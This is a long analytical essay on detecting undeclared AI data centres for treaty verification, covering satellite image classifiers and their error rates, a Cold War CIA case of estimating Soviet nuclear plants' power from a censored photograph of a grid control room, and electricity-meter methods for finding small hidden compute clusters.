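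Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI, but its turbines are in another state. An analyst looking closely at the data centre could miss them, and one who found the turbines first might mistake them for an ordinary power station, especially since they stand on the site of an old one. xAI has also taken over a former logistics warehouse of about 810,000 square feet in Southaven, according to the energy data company Cleanview. A search limited to new buildings would miss the warehouse, as it would have missed Colossus 1.

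## Clymer's image classifier and the 10-megawatt threshold

The imagery analyst who studied Colossus already knew which building to look at. Searching a whole country for undeclared data centres would involve far more images than people can examine, so a computer would have to sort them first. An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples and scores each new image by how closely it resembles one category. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built one for data centres in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on it for the claim that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, the size of a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

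### Four misses, all below 10 MW

A classifier's true positive rate is the share of real data centres that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other sites that it wrongly flags.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Clymer's classifier flagged every data centre above 10 MW in the sample. It missed all four data centres below 10 MW, which had capacities of 1.2, 0.5, 3.2 and 0.5 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university's computing cluster.

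The largest site the classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the capacity of the smallest one it found. Its performance could change anywhere between the two, so these results don't put the limit at exactly 10 MW. Four missed sites are also too few to show that the classifier can't detect small data centres. Even if it could detect half of all small data centres, it would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

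The bigger gap is that Koopmanschap and Barten give no false positive rate. They also don't describe the images, the type of model, the number of large sites in the sample, or the negatives (the ordinary and industrial buildings used to count false alarms), so it is unclear whether the negatives included any aluminium smelters. The 100% figure doesn't show that the classifier can tell data centres from smelters, because a program that flagged every large building with a substation would also find every large data centre.

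Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, also writes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW. He cites another work for this and doesn't test it, so his paper is not a second confirmation.

A true positive rate means little without the matching false positive rate, because both depend on a cut-off that the user chooses. The classifier gives each image a score, and images that score above the cut-off count as detections. A lower cut-off catches more real sites but also produces more false positives. *Satellite Monitoring of Terrestrial Plastic Waste* (2022) shows how large the effect can be. Its classifier searched the whole of Indonesia for rubbish dumps, and the results were checked against a list of 184 known dumps. It found 80% of them at high sensitivity, but only 40% at medium or low sensitivity. In other countries, human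 reviewers confirmed 53% of the candidates it found at low sensitivity.

The choice of negative examples matters just as much. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector that kept picking out ground graders, which are also yellow and found on building sites. After the detector was retrained with graders as a separate category, the share of its detections that were really excavators rose from 81% to 91%. A data centre classifier probably needs separate categories for smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines too. If Clymer trained his classifier only against houses, fields and shops, it could have learned to recognise heavy industry in general.

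### From cooling towers to ordinary air conditioning

Koopmanschap and Barten also give a physical reason to expect small sites to be harder to find. Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, but smaller data centres use the same kind of cooling equipment as many other buildings.

| AI chips on site | Power | Typical cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
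|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 square metres, 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% |

Computers drawing 10 MW fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten take from Clymer. Large water-cooled equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and most commercial buildings that have it are far bigger. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a row of tall cooling towers on the ground beside such a small building would be unusual.

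A 1 MW site has no cooling towers, because one or two air-cooled chillers of a few hundred tons each are enough (a ton of refrigeration is about 3.5 kW). Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices have the same chillers on a roof or a concrete pad. A 100 kW installation fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units look like any other air conditioning.

The last step of the argument is convincing, but the drop between 10 MW and 1 MW is less clear than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. By their own figures, 3% of smaller buildings have a cooling tower and 3% of all commercial buildings have a central chiller, yet they treat the tower as anomalous and the chiller as unremarkable. Parshall puts the US total at 5.9 million commercial buildings, so 3% means that about 175,000 smaller buildings have a cooling tower of some kind. Most are presumably small rooftop units. The survey behind these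 percentages also leaves out factories, where cooling towers are common.

Cooling towers are not a dependable sign of the largest data centres either. TeraWulf plans none for its 482 MW site at Hawesville, and Amazon's standard building has no visible fans. Cooling per square metre of building might be a better measure. Ten megawatts in 2,000 square metres is 5 kW per square metre, while an office needs roughly 0.1 kW. This measure would still single out a compact 1 MW data centre if the images were sharp enough to identify the chillers, so 10 MW may be a limit of Clymer's classifier rather than of satellite images in general.

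Lowering the power threshold adds many more candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Most of these don't train AI models, so even a classifier that identified every data centre correctly would leave an analyst with thousands of sites to sort through.

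A data centre at a fixed megawatt limit can also do more computing as chips improve. Parshall calculates that one of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers needs about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10 MW can power about 15,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

Clymer's sample consisted of data centres that nobody was hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten give a much weaker assurance about deliberate concealment. They write that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They add that they have not investigated concealment thoroughly and that the uncertainty is large.

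Koopmanschap and Barten use chip sales instead of images to get a rough ceiling on the number of unaccounted-for chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, because a million chips is more than Fairwater Atlanta holds.

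They say the threshold rests on a single analysis. They think one study is enough to show that detection at 10,000 H100-equivalents is possible, and that better methods or intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. The point about smaller sites is fair, but whether one study is enough depends on what detection means. Clymer's result shows that a program can recognise large data centres when given images of them, which is easier than finding them among all the other buildings in a country.

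Epoch AI can measure a site's cooling from a satellite image but usually needs a lead to find the site, which suggests how different the two tasks are. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as expecting some data centres to be so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. Epoch is concerned there about sites under 100 MW (ten times Clymer's threshold), which together "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

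### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a classifier finds all n data centres in a test. Its true detection rate, p, might still be below 100%, because a fairly good classifier will sometimes get a perfect score by luck. If the sites are independent of one another, the chance of finding all of them is p<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

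p<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 1 − 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Sites in the test, all found | Exact lower bound | 1 − 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 20 | 86% | 85% |
| 100 | 97% | 97% |
| 300 | 99% | 99% |

Koopmanschap and Barten report the perfect score without saying how many large sites Clymer's sample contained, which makes the score hard to interpret. If the sample contained ten, his classifier might still miss a quarter of such sites, whereas if it contained 300, the classifier would miss 1% at most.

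By the same arithmetic, a classifier that raises no false alarms in n ordinary buildings has a false positive rate of at most about 3/n, so a tester needs 3,000 buildings without a mistake to support a claim of 0.1%. The United States has too few smelters to support a similar claim about them. If a classifier rejected all four that are still running, its false positive rate on smelters could be as high as 53%. Adding old images of the 21 that have closed since 2000 would lower that bound to 11%, if the classifier rejected those too.

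In a test with 10,000 negatives, four of them smelters, a classifier could mistake every smelter for a data centre and still have an overall false positive rate of 0.04%. Testers should therefore report the false positive rate for smelters separately.

These bounds account only for chance. They hold only if the test sites resemble the ones an analyst will be looking for, but most known data centres are ones that companies have announced. Twenty nearly identical Amazon buildings would also provide much less evidence than twenty buildings of different designs.

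*OGNet* (2020) shows that a classifier can do worse across a whole country than on its test set. Its neural network, which detects oil refineries in aerial photographs, found every refinery in the test set. When run over the United States, it found 108 of the 147 refineries (73%) listed in four public databases.

### A thousand false alarms

OGNet's false alarms increased even more. Three quarters of its detections in the test were refineries, compared with 6% in the US run, even excluding two regions with especially many false detections. Among the 1,902 remaining US detections, human reviewers found 114 refineries, 336 petroleum terminals, which are a useful by-product, and 1,452 sites that were neither.

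Much of the drop is probably due to the rarity of refineries. The published scores imply that refineries made up about 1.2% of the test images and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the rest. That error rate is tolerable in the test set, but refineries are much rarer across a whole country, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are refineries to find.

The likelihood ratio makes this exact. For a classifier's flag, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the odds that a site is a data centre by this ratio gives the new odds:

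odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds before the test depend on the base rate, the share of all the sites searched that really are undeclared data centres.

Take a country with a million buildings, ten of which are undeclared data centres. These numbers are only illustrative, but Parshall estimates that 943,000 US commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average, so a million is a realistic number to search. Let the classifier find 95% of data centres and wrongly flag 0.1% of everything else. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, which sounds decisive. The search then flags:

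- 9.5 of the ten data centres, on average
- 0.1% of the other 999,990 buildings, or about 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one flagged building in a hundred is a data centre. The formula gives the same answer, since odds of 1 to 100,000 multiplied by 950 come to about 1 to 105.

Nobody can do this calculation for Clymer's classifier without a false positive rate. If its true positive rate were 100%, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and a rate of 10% would give a ratio of 10. At the 10% rate, the classifier would raise 100,000 false alarms across a million buildings.

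A thousand false alarms is manageable if a person only has to look at each picture, as OGNet's reviewers did with nearly twice as many, but it is much harder to handle if the next step is to send inspectors into a foreign country. An analyst can shorten the list by first excluding buildings too small to hold a 10 MW site. Smelters would add little to the list, since the United States has only four and their locations are well known. Most of the false alarms would come from more common buildings with a lot of cooling, such as cold stores.

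### Why a second kind of evidence beats a sharper picture

Even if better images let the classifier find all ten data centres and halved its false alarms, it would still flag 500 ordinary buildings. Suppose instead that the analyst keeps the original images but also learns how steadily each flagged building uses electricity.

Parshall reports that in a sample of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six (0.75%) had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Assuming that three quarters of undeclared data centres are that steady, a load factor above 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.0075 = 100. With only six such buildings in the sample, chance variation means the ratio could be anywhere from about 45 to 270. If a flag and a steady load are independent evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply to give 95,000.

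| Search of a million buildings | Data centres found, out of ten | False alarms | Share of flagged buildings that are data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Sharper images | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Original images, then load factor | 7.1 | 7.5 | 49% |

An analyst who requires a steady load as well as a match in the images loses about a quarter of the data centres that the images had found. Treating a less steady load as a reason to doubt a site rather than rule it out would recover some of them.

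Sharper images help less because many false alarms have causes other than blur. A Bitcoin mine, for example, has fans and transformers like a data centre, and sharper images would still show them. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar point about aircraft and drones, which can take pictures with centimetre detail and from the side but still show only the outside of a building. A second image classifier has the same weakness. If it also flagged 80% of the first one's thousand false alarms, 800 would remain.

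The table's figure of 7.5 false alarms is optimistic because the calculation treats images and electricity use as independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten do. The instruments are independent, but buildings that look like data centres in images are more likely than average to resemble them in electricity use too. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of places with a flat load includes cryptocurrency mines and commercial buildings with a lot of refrigeration, both of which also have rows of cooling equipment outside. If 10% of the classifier's false alarms had a load factor above 0.9, instead of 0.75%, 100 false alarms would remain and the second likelihood ratio would be 7.5 instead of 100. That would still be a larger improvement than the sharper images gave.

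The best second test also depends on what the site might be if it isn't a data centre. A steady load is strong evidence against an office or a shop, but it doesn't help rule out a smelter, because nearly every working potline has a load factor close to 1, which makes the likelihood ratio about 0.75. If the site might be a smelter, the analyst would learn far more by testing the air downwind for CF4, but that test wouldn't help separate a data centre from a cold store.

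## How the CIA traced Soviet uranium plants through the Urals power grid

In the late 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much electricity Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals used. The region was full of steel mills, mines and electric railways, and aluminium smelters drew on the same grid. The CIA had no meter readings, and Soviet censors treated the power network as secret. Lowenhaupt's 1967 article in the agency's journal, *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how a colleague worked out the answer from a magazine photograph.

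The CIA studied electricity supply to estimate how much bomb material a plant could make. The uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors repeatedly push uranium gas through porous barriers to concentrate the isotope U-235. The compressors run day and night and need enormous amounts of power. Plutonium reactors stood further south at Kyshtym, and a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura in the north held a nuclear site of unknown purpose. The CIA already knew or suspected that all three were nuclear sites, so its task was to measure how much power they received.

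CIA analysts tried two methods. Economists estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted what ordinary users consumed, and attributed the remainder to the nuclear plants. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power supply for Boston Edison, studied the lines and power stations feeding each site. Managers doubted that either method would give reliable figures.

### A map from a censored photograph

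In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the Sverdlovsk control room for the Urals grid, from the July issue of the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off the edges of the diagram.

Reeves first identified a hydroelectric station on the Kama river, recognising the arrangement of its transmission lines from a Soviet trade journal. Published reports described two 220-kilovolt (kV) lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met another line from the east. He could name several more stations by following those lines across the diagram. One had eight symbols that looked like generators and another had five, which matched the generator counts reported by a British delegation that had visited both stations in 1957.

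Reeves used distances to fill some of the gaps. A Soviet book gave the length of the first 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Measured along the railway, that distance reached only Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union photographed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines, and the width of a strip suggested how many lines it held. One balloon had photographed the 220 kV route bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves concluded that the big power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the two northern nuclear sites.

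The work took about five months. Lowenhaupt lists 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and perhaps 25 local photographs. Reeves used the magazine picture as a framework for arranging this material, but the picture alone would have revealed little.

### From lines to megawatts

Reeves found that seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk. Lowenhaupt does not reproduce the calculation that followed, but a rough one shows how much the lines alone can reveal. A long line's natural load, a common guide to what it carries comfortably, is:

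P = V<sup>2</sup> / Z

A line's natural load is V²/Z, where V is the voltage and Z is the line's surge impedance, about 400 ohms for a simple design. That gives 121 MW for a 220 kV line and 30 MW for a 110 kV line. The ten lines together come to about 575 MW. Short lines can carry two or three times their natural load, so the upper limit might be from 1,150 to 1,700 MW. The plant could also have been using much less than its lines could deliver.

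Reeves therefore also needed information about the power stations, to see how much electricity was available and where else it could go. In April 1959 he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American uranium plant at Oak Ridge used. His estimates were 150 MW for Kyshtym, plus or minus 30%, and up to 100 MW for Nizhnyaya Tura.

Three months later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the two northern sites. From those pictures, analysts concluded that Reeves's figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10% too high, which would put the true figure near 910 MW. This correction was itself an estimate, not a meter reading. *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA article, describes how such pictures could take months of expert work to interpret. The U-2 also confirmed the layout of the substations at Nizhnyaya Tura, though Lowenhaupt reports no check on the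 power used there. Cloud hid Kyshtym, leaving Verkh Neyvinsk as the only one of the three sites whose power estimate was checked.

### How errors collect in the remainder

Subtraction looks simpler than Reeves's method, but every mistake about the region ends up in the answer. If G is the electricity that the power stations send out and U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub> and so on are the known users, the hidden load is:

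R = G − (U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + …)

When the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the error in R is the square root of the sum of their squares:

σ<sub>R</sub> = √(σ<sub>G</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

This example uses an invented region with no power lines to its neighbours. The errors in the table are standard errors, so each range has about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value.

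| | Estimate (MW) | Error if smelter output is known | Error if smelter output is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from power stations | 2,000 | ±60 | ±60 |
| Towns, railways and line losses | 700 | ±50 | ±50 |
| Other factories and mines | 500 | ±50 | ±50 |
| Aluminium smelter | 400 | ±20 | ±200 |
| **Remainder** | **400** | **±95** | **±220** |

An analyst who knows the smelter's output can be confident that something is using the missing 400 MW. If the analyst knows only that the smelter makes between 130,000 and 400,000 tonnes a year, the 95% range for the missing power runs from below zero to more than 800 MW. Uncertainty about the smelter is then larger than all the other uncertainties combined, so better figures for the towns or the power stations would hardly help.

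The errors may not be independent, either. An analyst who assumes that power stations run at full capacity, and takes factory output from old statistics, will overestimate generation and underestimate industry's power use, and both mistakes enlarge the remainder. If every error in the table were in the same direction, the total error would be 180 MW if the smelter's power use is well known and 360 MW if it is uncertain.

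If a smelter has secretly stopped, the analyst will underestimate the hidden load. They still subtract 400 MW for the smelter and report only 400 MW, when the real figure is 800 MW.

*History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) estimates how much Soviet enrichment work went into weapons by subtracting other uses from the total. It measures the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). Soviet plants had produced an estimated 400 ± 20 million SWU by the end of 1987. Fuel for power stations and exports took 107 ± 7 million, naval fuel 28.5 ± 6 million and research reactors 0.5 million, which left 264 ± 22 million for weapons. The relative error grew only from 5% to about 8%, because the remainder was two-thirds of the total.

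The nuclear share of the Urals grid was much smaller. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) puts the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, while Reeves's three estimates come to 1,250 MW at most. A 5% error in the regional total would be 325 MW, about a quarter of Reeves's maximum, and estimating what ordinary users consumed would introduce further error. Tracing the power lines into each site avoided most of this problem, because Reeves did not have to account for every factory in the Urals. Subtracting other users' consumption from the regional total would not work for a site near the 10 MW threshold, because 10 MW is smaller than any of the errors in the table.

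### Aluminium at Kamensk or uranium at Verkh Neyvinsk?

The Urals had aluminium smelters at Kamensk and, much further north, at Krasnoturinsk. Lowenhaupt mentions a large power station at Kamensk that mainly supplied the smelter there, and the 1961 report gives the station's capacity as 400 MW. To estimate the smelter's electricity use, an analyst would have needed to know its efficiency as well as its output. At the 16.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram implied by Hawesville's figures, a smelter uses about a quarter more electricity than a modern one with the same output. Soviet efficiency also changed over time. The CIA's *The Soviet Aluminum Industry* (1984) says imported control technology helped reduce the industry's high power consumption.

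In 1961, photo analysts tried to find out where two new power lines from the town of Asbest led. Reports said the lines were under construction, but not whether they went to Kamensk, which had an aluminium plant, or to Verkh Neyvinsk, which had a uranium plant. The answer would have suggested which industry was getting more power. The analysts had satellite and aircraft photographs, but cloud, haze and drifting snow covered much of the region, and they found no trace of either line in the clear areas. South of a nuclear power station then under construction, they could faintly see some lines, one of which might have led to Kamensk, but their report did not settle where the lines from Asbest went.

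A line to Kamensk would not have proved that the extra electricity was for aluminium, because Kamensk was also a junction on the regional grid. Rectifiers would not have been a reliable sign of a smelter either. Smelters need them, but according to the report, the six substations serving the uranium plant also contained them.

The same analysts searched for new industry between Sverdlovsk and Verkhniy Ufaley that might explain the area's large power supply. This was much more like a search for an undeclared data centre than Reeves's work had been. They found nothing significant in the areas free of cloud. The surplus might have had an ordinary explanation, such as generating capacity built ahead of demand, or cloud might have hidden the plant using it.

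### Power was not the same as output

Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering Soviet diffusion plants but remained very uncertain about how much enriched uranium they made. It did not know how efficient the plants were and could not work this out from photographs of their roofs.

An analyst who estimated the power used at Verkh Neyvinsk, now called Novouralsk, almost perfectly could still have overstated its production by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5 by assuming American efficiency. American diffusion plants used roughly 2,500–3,000 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. At that rate, 910 MW would have produced about 2.7–3.2 million units a year. Podvig's later history puts the plant's annual capacity at 0.9 million units at the end of 1957 and about 1.8 million in 1962.

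The Soviet Union was also replacing diffusion with centrifuges, which spin the gas to separate the isotopes. A pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges began running at Novouralsk in 1957, and a full-scale plant followed in the 1960s. US intelligence missed the change. A 1964 estimate judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

Engineers later fitted centrifuges in several layers inside the old diffusion halls, as Bukharin explains in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (2004). By the end of the transition, the enrichment plants used about a tenth as much electricity and had two to three times the capacity, so each unit of enrichment took 20 to 30 times less electricity. Podvig estimates that the first full-scale centrifuge plant raised Novouralsk's capacity by 40%. If its centrifuges had the same 20- to 30-fold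 advantage over diffusion, it would have added only 1–2% to the site's electricity use, too little to notice in an estimate with a 15% margin. Each new generation of AI chips also delivers more computing per watt, though the gain is much smaller.

### Which parts of the method still work

A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts from the grid needs transmission lines, a substation and power stations, and an analyst can follow the lines to look for it. In 1961 analysts noticed two probable 110 kV routes running into a cloud-covered area near Arti, where maps showed no industry that would need them, and marked the area for further study. According to Gresham, a writer on military history, Lowenhaupt had also chosen targets for U-2 flights by looking for places with plenty of water and more generating capacity than local users needed. Today an outside analyst without the grid operator's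 meter data could still look for a large line with no obvious customer.

A site that generates its own electricity can use more power than its outside lines deliver. The Soviet Union had an early example. In September 1958, its delegates at a Geneva conference announced a nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia". Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* recounts how this became the key to understanding Soviet plutonium production. Several reactors at the Siberian nuclear site of Seversk made electricity as well as plutonium, and the site had its own uranium enrichment plant, so counting only the outside lines would have understated what it could use. At Colossus in the spring of 2025, Reeves's method would have found less than half of the full load, because on-site turbines supplied the rest.

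Construction is also faster now. Reeves spent about five months on his map, slightly longer than xAI took to get the first computers at Colossus running, so a map made at that pace today could be out of date before anyone finished it.

Data centres also use far more power per square metre of floor. The D-4 diffusion plant at Novouralsk had about 60,000 square metres of floor and roughly a ninth of the site's enrichment capacity in 1957. If it used a ninth of the 910 MW, that was about 1.7 kW per square metre, or somewhat more if its machines were less efficient than the newer ones nearby. The 10 MW data centre in Koopmanschap and Barten's example uses 5 kW per square metre. At that density, 100 MW of computers would need 20,000 square metres, about a third of D-4's floor area, and could fit in an ordinary large warehouse.

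## Searching the US power grid for unreported computing

Reeves had no meter readings, so he worked from power lines and power stations. A government searching its own country would have those readings. US utilities meter about 20 million commercial customers and a million industrial ones. Two studies from late 2026 examine what electricity meters could reveal about AI. Parshall looks for undeclared computers, while Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask whether a data centre already known to inspectors is training a model.

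### What a steady load can rule out

A potline is one of the steadiest large loads on any grid. Its rectifiers hold the current constant, so its power changes only when the voltage does. If an anode effect raises the voltage of one of the example smelter's 450 pots by 4 volts, the potline's power rises by 1.6 MW, or about 0.2%. Over months the load drifts a little as crews shut down worn-out pots and start new ones.

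Some smelters vary their load on purpose. Alcoa's Warrick smelter in Indiana has sold short-term balancing to the regional grid, and the German producer Trimet has refitted pots at Essen to run at about a quarter above or below their normal power. If the 760 MW example smelter used that full range, it would peak at 950 MW and its load factor would fall to 0.8. An analyst who expected every smelter to have a flat load would misjudge it.

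Electric arc furnaces draw power far less steadily. The current jumps within a fraction of a second as scrap shifts under the electrodes, and the load drops to almost nothing between batches. A furnace that draws 100 MW for 40 minutes of every hour and 5 MW for the other 20 has a load factor of 0.68.

Cryptocurrency mines run at full power until electricity becomes expensive. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes them as highly responsive to price in the short run. They can also stop almost instantly. Parshall cites a test in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where the power company cut off the internet in two villages without warning. The load fell by 3.2 MW, equivalent to about 900 mining machines. But a mine that shuts down completely for 5% of the hours in a month still has a load factor of 0.95.

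AI training's power draw can look steady or variable depending on how often the meter records it. In one recorded job on 16 H100 chips, the chips drew about 11 kW for nearly six seconds, then about 8.6 kW for four and a half, and repeated this cycle throughout the run. A commercial meter usually stores one reading every 15 minutes, which averages about 88 of these cycles, so the job would look almost perfectly flat. The power used for inference, or running a finished model for its users, rises and falls with demand. In the five recordings that Xie and colleagues analysed, most of the variation in training power occurred over 1–10 seconds, compared with tens of seconds or longer for inference serving live requests. All five came from single servers, so they don't show how a whole data centre behaves.

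| Load | Over seconds | Over days | Over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | Almost constant | Flat, unless it sells balancing to the grid | Slow drift as pots stop and start |
| Arc furnace | Large, irregular jumps | Up and down with every batch | Gaps for maintenance |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Almost constant, but can stop at once | Flat except when power is expensive | More shutdowns when power is scarce |
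| AI training | Regular pulses | Flat while a run lasts | Steps as runs end and new chips arrive |
| AI inference | Irregular | Follows users' waking hours | Grows with demand |

On 15-minute data, a load factor close to 1 makes an office, a shop or a steel mill unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish between smelters, mines and AI training. The categories used by NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, don't separate them either. NERC groups data centres, mines, factories and arc furnaces together as large loads with rapid, major swings in demand.

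A long record of a site's load is useful mainly because it may include interruptions. A load that falls to zero for a day and returns to full power within an hour cannot be a potline, because the pots would have begun to freeze, but a data centre can do this easily. In July 2024 a fault on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States caused data centres drawing 1,500 MW to drop off the grid together. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), which studies how such customers affect the grid, reports that data centres and mines can ramp up or down within seconds, unlike the motor-driven loads that engineers planned the grid around. A record without interruptions is little help in identifying a site, because a well-run data centre may go years without one.

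### A 26-kilowatt island

Parshall considers sites far smaller than a smelter. Developers can split a training run among many separate clusters, which he calls islands. Each island holds a complete copy of the model, trains it independently for a while and then exchanges updates with the others. The smallest island he considers has 16 H100 chips, which is the registration threshold in one draft treaty.

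He estimates its power from the rating of a standard server, which is 10.2 kW for eight chips:

16 × (10.2 kW / 8) × 0.8 × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

The factor of 0.8 is used because real jobs draw about 80% of the rated power, and the 1.6 adds 60% for cooling. Cooling might add anywhere from 30% to 110%, which gives a range of 21–34 kW. Even the low figure is 17 times what an average American household uses. An island in a house would use at least half the capacity of the street's transformer and would need air conditioning all winter. Parshall therefore rules out homes and looks only at commercial and industrial customers.

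An island with its own meter would stand out because it runs day and night, while most businesses close. In his measured sample, six of 796 larger buildings had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If such steady loads are as rare nationwide, a load factor test would flag about 7,100 of the 943,000 US commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW. Because this estimate is based on only six buildings, the real number could be from about 2,600 to 15,000. Inspectors could visit that many once, and most would turn out to be cold stores or other businesses that they could permanently rule out.

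The sample is less representative than the calculation assumes. It consists mostly of university and public buildings, with data from 2016 and 2017, and contains hardly any factories. Parshall also checked a simulated version of the whole US building stock, in which practically no building was that steady, but the simulation makes buildings too variable. Its larger buildings have a median annual load factor of 0.33, compared with 0.46 for the measured ones. In the measured sample, 32 buildings, or 4%, had a load factor above 0.9 in at least one month. An inspector with only a few weeks of data would therefore have about five times as many buildings to check as one with a full year of data.

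### Computers behind a larger customer's meter

If the island sits inside a factory or hospital and shares its meter, the utility records only the total. Parshall assumes that the utility would notice an island that used 20% or more of its host's normal load, so a host has to average at least five times the island's load to mask it. By his count, about 235,000 US sites could mask a 16-chip island, but fewer than a thousand could mask one with 2,048 chips, which draws 3.3 MW.

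He tested the 20% assumption on 804 real meters by adding an island's constant load to each and checking whether monthly consumption rose by a fifth and stayed up for six months. Among customers that used between one and five times as much as the island, this simple test missed 17–26% of the islands. It also flagged 17 of the 804 meters with no load added. Counting the missed islands roughly doubles the number of sites that inspectors must consider. The 20% assumption is therefore optimistic for a test this crude, though a utility with better data could presumably detect islands more reliably.

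At the top of the scale, the possible hosts are the industries that this reference compares with data centres. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, completed in two years at a single site, would take about 20,000 H100s:

10<sup>27</sup> / (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second × 40% × 740 days) ≈ 19,800 chips

They would draw about 32 MW, well above the 10 MW at which he expects satellites to find a data centre. A host site would have to draw roughly 150 MW on average. He counts about fifty industrial sites in the United States at that level, including refineries, chemical works, steel mills, smelters, chlor-alkali plants and chip factories. About half of them rely on their own generators. The count excludes data centres and cryptocurrency mines because a treaty would require their owners to declare them.

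A large smelter can mask a data centre's load. Adding 32 MW of computing to the 760 MW example smelter raises its load by 4% and leaves it just as steady. Dividing the site's electricity by its metal output would then give 13.9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram instead of 13.3, which is unremarkable because the plants in this reference range from 12.5 to 16.8. Several years of records from the same plant would be more useful, because a smelter's energy use per kilogram normally changes slowly. The smelter could keep its total load the same by making about 21,000 tonnes less metal a year, but the change would then appear in its sales.

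Parshall makes a similar point about sites that generate their own power. Their consumption may not appear on a utility's meter, but they report generation monthly, and grid operators measure any surplus they sell. An investigator can compare these figures with the plant's production. All of these checks assume honest records. They also matter less with only fifty sites, because an inspectorate could visit every site instead of choosing among them.

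### How many sites to inspect

For smaller islands, inspectors would have to pick sites at random. Suppose a training run uses S islands, each at a different site, among N possible hosts. Inspectors visit k of the hosts, and a visit to the right host succeeds with probability d. Any one island then has a chance d × k/N of discovery. The chance that all S escape is approximately:

(1 − d × k/N)<sup>S</sup>

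Inspectors want the chance of finding at least one island to reach a target g, so they set this expression equal to 1 − g and solve for k:

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)<sup>1/S</sup>] / d

For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations spread over 131 islands of 16 chips, with N at about 235,000, g at 95% and every visit successful, the expression in square brackets is 2.26%. Inspectors then need about 5,300 visits over the two years, or 2,650 a year.

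Parshall's results for different runs are below. The last column applies when inspectors don't know the islands' size and have to cover every size at once.

| Operations in the run | 16-chip islands | 128-chip islands | 2,048-chip islands | Size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 24,112 a year (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) | 39,966 |
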